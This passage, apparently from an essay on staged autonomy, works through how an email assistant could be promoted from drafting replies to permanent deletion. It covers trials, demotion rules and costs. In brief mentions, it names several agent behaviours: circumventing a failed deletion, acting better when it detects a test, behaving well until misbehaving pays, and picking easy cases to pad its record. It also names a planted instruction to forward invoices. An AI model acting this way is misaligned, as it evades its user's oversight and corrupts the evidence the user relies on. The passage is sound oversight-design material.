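Evidence about the new scope has to come from some kind of trial. The easiest is to log the actions an agent proposes without carrying them out. *The Agentic Company OS* (2026) calls this the "shadow" level. It sets levels separately for each skill, so a sales agent might assess potential customers freely but only draft contract terms. It does not specify how results should move a skill from one level to the next.

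For the email assistant, the software could offer a delete tool that records each request but deletes nothing. The user would learn which real messages the assistant would have deleted, and about how often it would have been wrong. The log would not capture the consequences of a deletion, or how the assistant behaves in a mailbox it has already changed. Either reply from the tool could cause problems. If it reports success, the assistant may be confused to find the message still there, and if it reports an error, the assistant may look for another way to delete the message, as agents did in the experiments by Yang and colleagues.

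A sandbox with invented mail can include cases that are too rare or too dangerous to wait for, such as a hidden instruction to forward every invoice. But its builder chooses the cases, so it gives little idea of how often they occur in real mail. An agent may also recognise the test and behave better than usual, a problem that Shajari says his notion of applicability does not address.

A copy of the real mailbox is as large and disorganized as the original, and would probably have exposed the lost instruction in the OpenClaw incident. It can't reproduce exchanges with other people, because nobody replies to mail from a copy. The user must also cut the assistant off from the outside world during the trial, because the copied documents are as confidential as the originals.

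A copy can reveal mistakes that normally take months to appear. The user could reconstruct the mailbox from a year ago, ask the assistant what to delete, and check which of those messages the user later answered or forwarded. Within an afternoon, the user could discover that the assistant would have deleted a receipt the accountant needed at tax time. The check would usually miss messages that the user only reread.

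Small quotas expose the agent to real consequences while limiting the damage. An assistant allowed five deletions a day can make 420 in twelve weeks, and if none is a mistake, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is about 0.7%. However, it may choose the five most obvious pieces of junk each day, and its record would then be weak evidence about harder choices. It would be better for the software to pick five at random from everything the assistant wants to delete. A quota also leaves long runs untested, since five deletions will not fill the assistant's context.

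Delayed or reversible execution comes closest to actual autonomy. The software can hold outgoing mail for an hour, or move messages to the trash instead of deleting them. This misses any mistake that becomes apparent only after the delay, and it protects the user only if somebody checks in the meantime.

None of these methods helps much against an agent that behaves well until it has enough to gain by misbehaving, because a trial that is safe for the user usually offers such an agent little to gain. The research on starting small addresses this case.

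### A ladder for the email assistant

The table sets out one possible sequence of promotions, from drafting to permanent deletion. The figures in it are illustrative.

| Step | Already observed | What is new | Assumption that bridges the gap | Go back a step if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Draft replies, which the user reads | Tests on invented mail | Real correspondents and topics | The user catches serious errors | The user misses more than a fifth of planted errors (switch the assistant off for now) |
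| 2. Send routine replies after an hour's delay | 300 routine drafts in a row without a serious error, plus seeded checks | Text that nobody has read reaches people, who answer it | Unread replies are as good as the ones the user read | A reply goes to the wrong person, or a weekly sample of 50 contains three errors |
| 3. Archive messages | A log of what it would have archived, compared with the user's own choices | Messages leave the inbox before the user sees them | The user's past choices show what the user needs to see | The user misses a deadline because of an archived message |
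| 4. Move messages to the trash | Its archiving, a log of proposed deletions, and a trial on a year-old copy | Messages disappear after a while unless someone restores them | A weekly check finds mistakes before the trash empties | The check finds any message that mattered |
| 5. Permanently delete five messages a day, with a backup | Several months of choices for the trash | A tool that bypasses the trash | The assistant chooses the same messages with the new tool, and the backup works | The user needs the backup, or the assistant tries to exceed its quota |
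| 6. Permanently delete without a backup | A clean record at step 5 | Nobody can recover a message | Mistakes too rare or too slow to have appeared so far are tolerable | Any mistake comes to light, though going back will not recover the message |

The steps are ordered by potential harm, but each step doesn't always provide evidence for the next. Sending good replies doesn't show that the assistant can archive well, so the evidence for step 3 comes almost entirely from the log of proposed actions. A user could reasonably let the assistant archive messages before letting it send any. From step 3 to step 5, each step provides evidence for the next because the assistant makes much the same judgment each time about which messages the user can do without.

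The gap before step 2 is the easiest to test. The user can keep reading a random sample of replies during the hour's delay and compare their error rate with that of the old drafts. At step 5, the user can restore a few messages from the backup before the first deletion to check that it works. The assumption at step 6 concerns the mistakes that no earlier step revealed, and no trial would test it.

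Some changes are promotions at any step of the ladder, such as letting the assistant work through thousands of messages in one session. Before allowing that, the user should run the forced-compression test on a copy of the mailbox. Increasing the number of similar actions within a step is simpler, and confidence bootstrapping may apply to it.

The user can also enforce a ceiling by granting only the Gmail permission that excludes permanent deletion. The assistant then cannot get past step 4, no matter how good its record is.

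### How sensitive should demotion be?

HAIF makes promotion slow and demotion fast to stop teams from delegating too much too early. But a rule that demotes too readily will often penalize agents that were only unlucky. Suppose the user checks 50 randomly chosen sent replies each week to tell a good assistant (errors in 1% of replies) from a bad one (errors in 6%).

| Rule | Good assistant demoted in a given week | Good assistant demoted within 12 weeks | Bad assistant demoted in the first week |
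|---|---|---|---|
| Two or more errors in the sample | 9% | 67% | 81% |
| Three or more errors in the sample | 1.4% | 15% | 58% |

The stricter rule would demote a good assistant at least once in most three-month periods, and a user who saw this happen a few times might well stop applying it. The looser rule takes longer to demote a bad assistant, but probably not much longer, since it has an 83% chance of doing so within two weeks. The looser rule seems better for routine replies. A single leaked document or lost contract should be enough for demotion, because waiting for a pattern would risk another serious loss.

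Demotion also needs a signal that survives the promotion, such as a weekly sample that the user really reads.

### Is slow promotion worth the cost?

Every week at a lower step costs the user time. A longer trial is worth having if

q × d × L > c × T,

where q is the chance that the assistant is unfit for the next step, d is the chance that the longer trial would reveal this, L is the loss before the user would notice and demote it, c is the weekly cost of waiting, and T is the number of extra weeks.

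Suppose the assistant would save the user 1.25 hours a week by sending its own routine replies. Keeping it on drafting for four more weeks would then lose the user five hours of savings. Let q be 20% and d be 80%. If a bad assistant sends 250 replies in its first week and makes 15 errors that each take ten minutes to fix, L is 2.5 hours. The longer trial saves 0.2 × 0.8 × 2.5 = 0.4 hours on average, far less than the five hours lost, so the user should promote the assistant now and keep checking the weekly sample.

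The answer changes if a few of the errors are serious. If one error in a hundred loses the user a client worth 200 hours of work, L rises to 32.5 hours and the expected saving to 5.2 hours, slightly more than the time spent to get it. The decision then depends on a figure the user can only guess. The user could avoid guessing by leaving important clients out of step 2 and promoting the assistant for all other clients.

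Caution has another drawback that the formula leaves out. A user who approves drafts for months will probably read them less and less carefully, so the later part of a long trial may provide worse evidence than the first few weeks. A short trial with planted errors is probably better than a long one without them.

Permanent deletion is the clearest case for stopping. It saves the user almost no time compared with moving messages to the trash, because the trash empties itself. Even a small chance of losing an important message outweighs the benefit of steps 5 and 6, so most users should leave the assistant at step 4. Stopping early is harder for a company that wants an agent to pay its invoices, because the agent is of little use until it can pay them. The company can still hold each payment for a day, cap the amounts and limit the agent to suppliers it has paid before.
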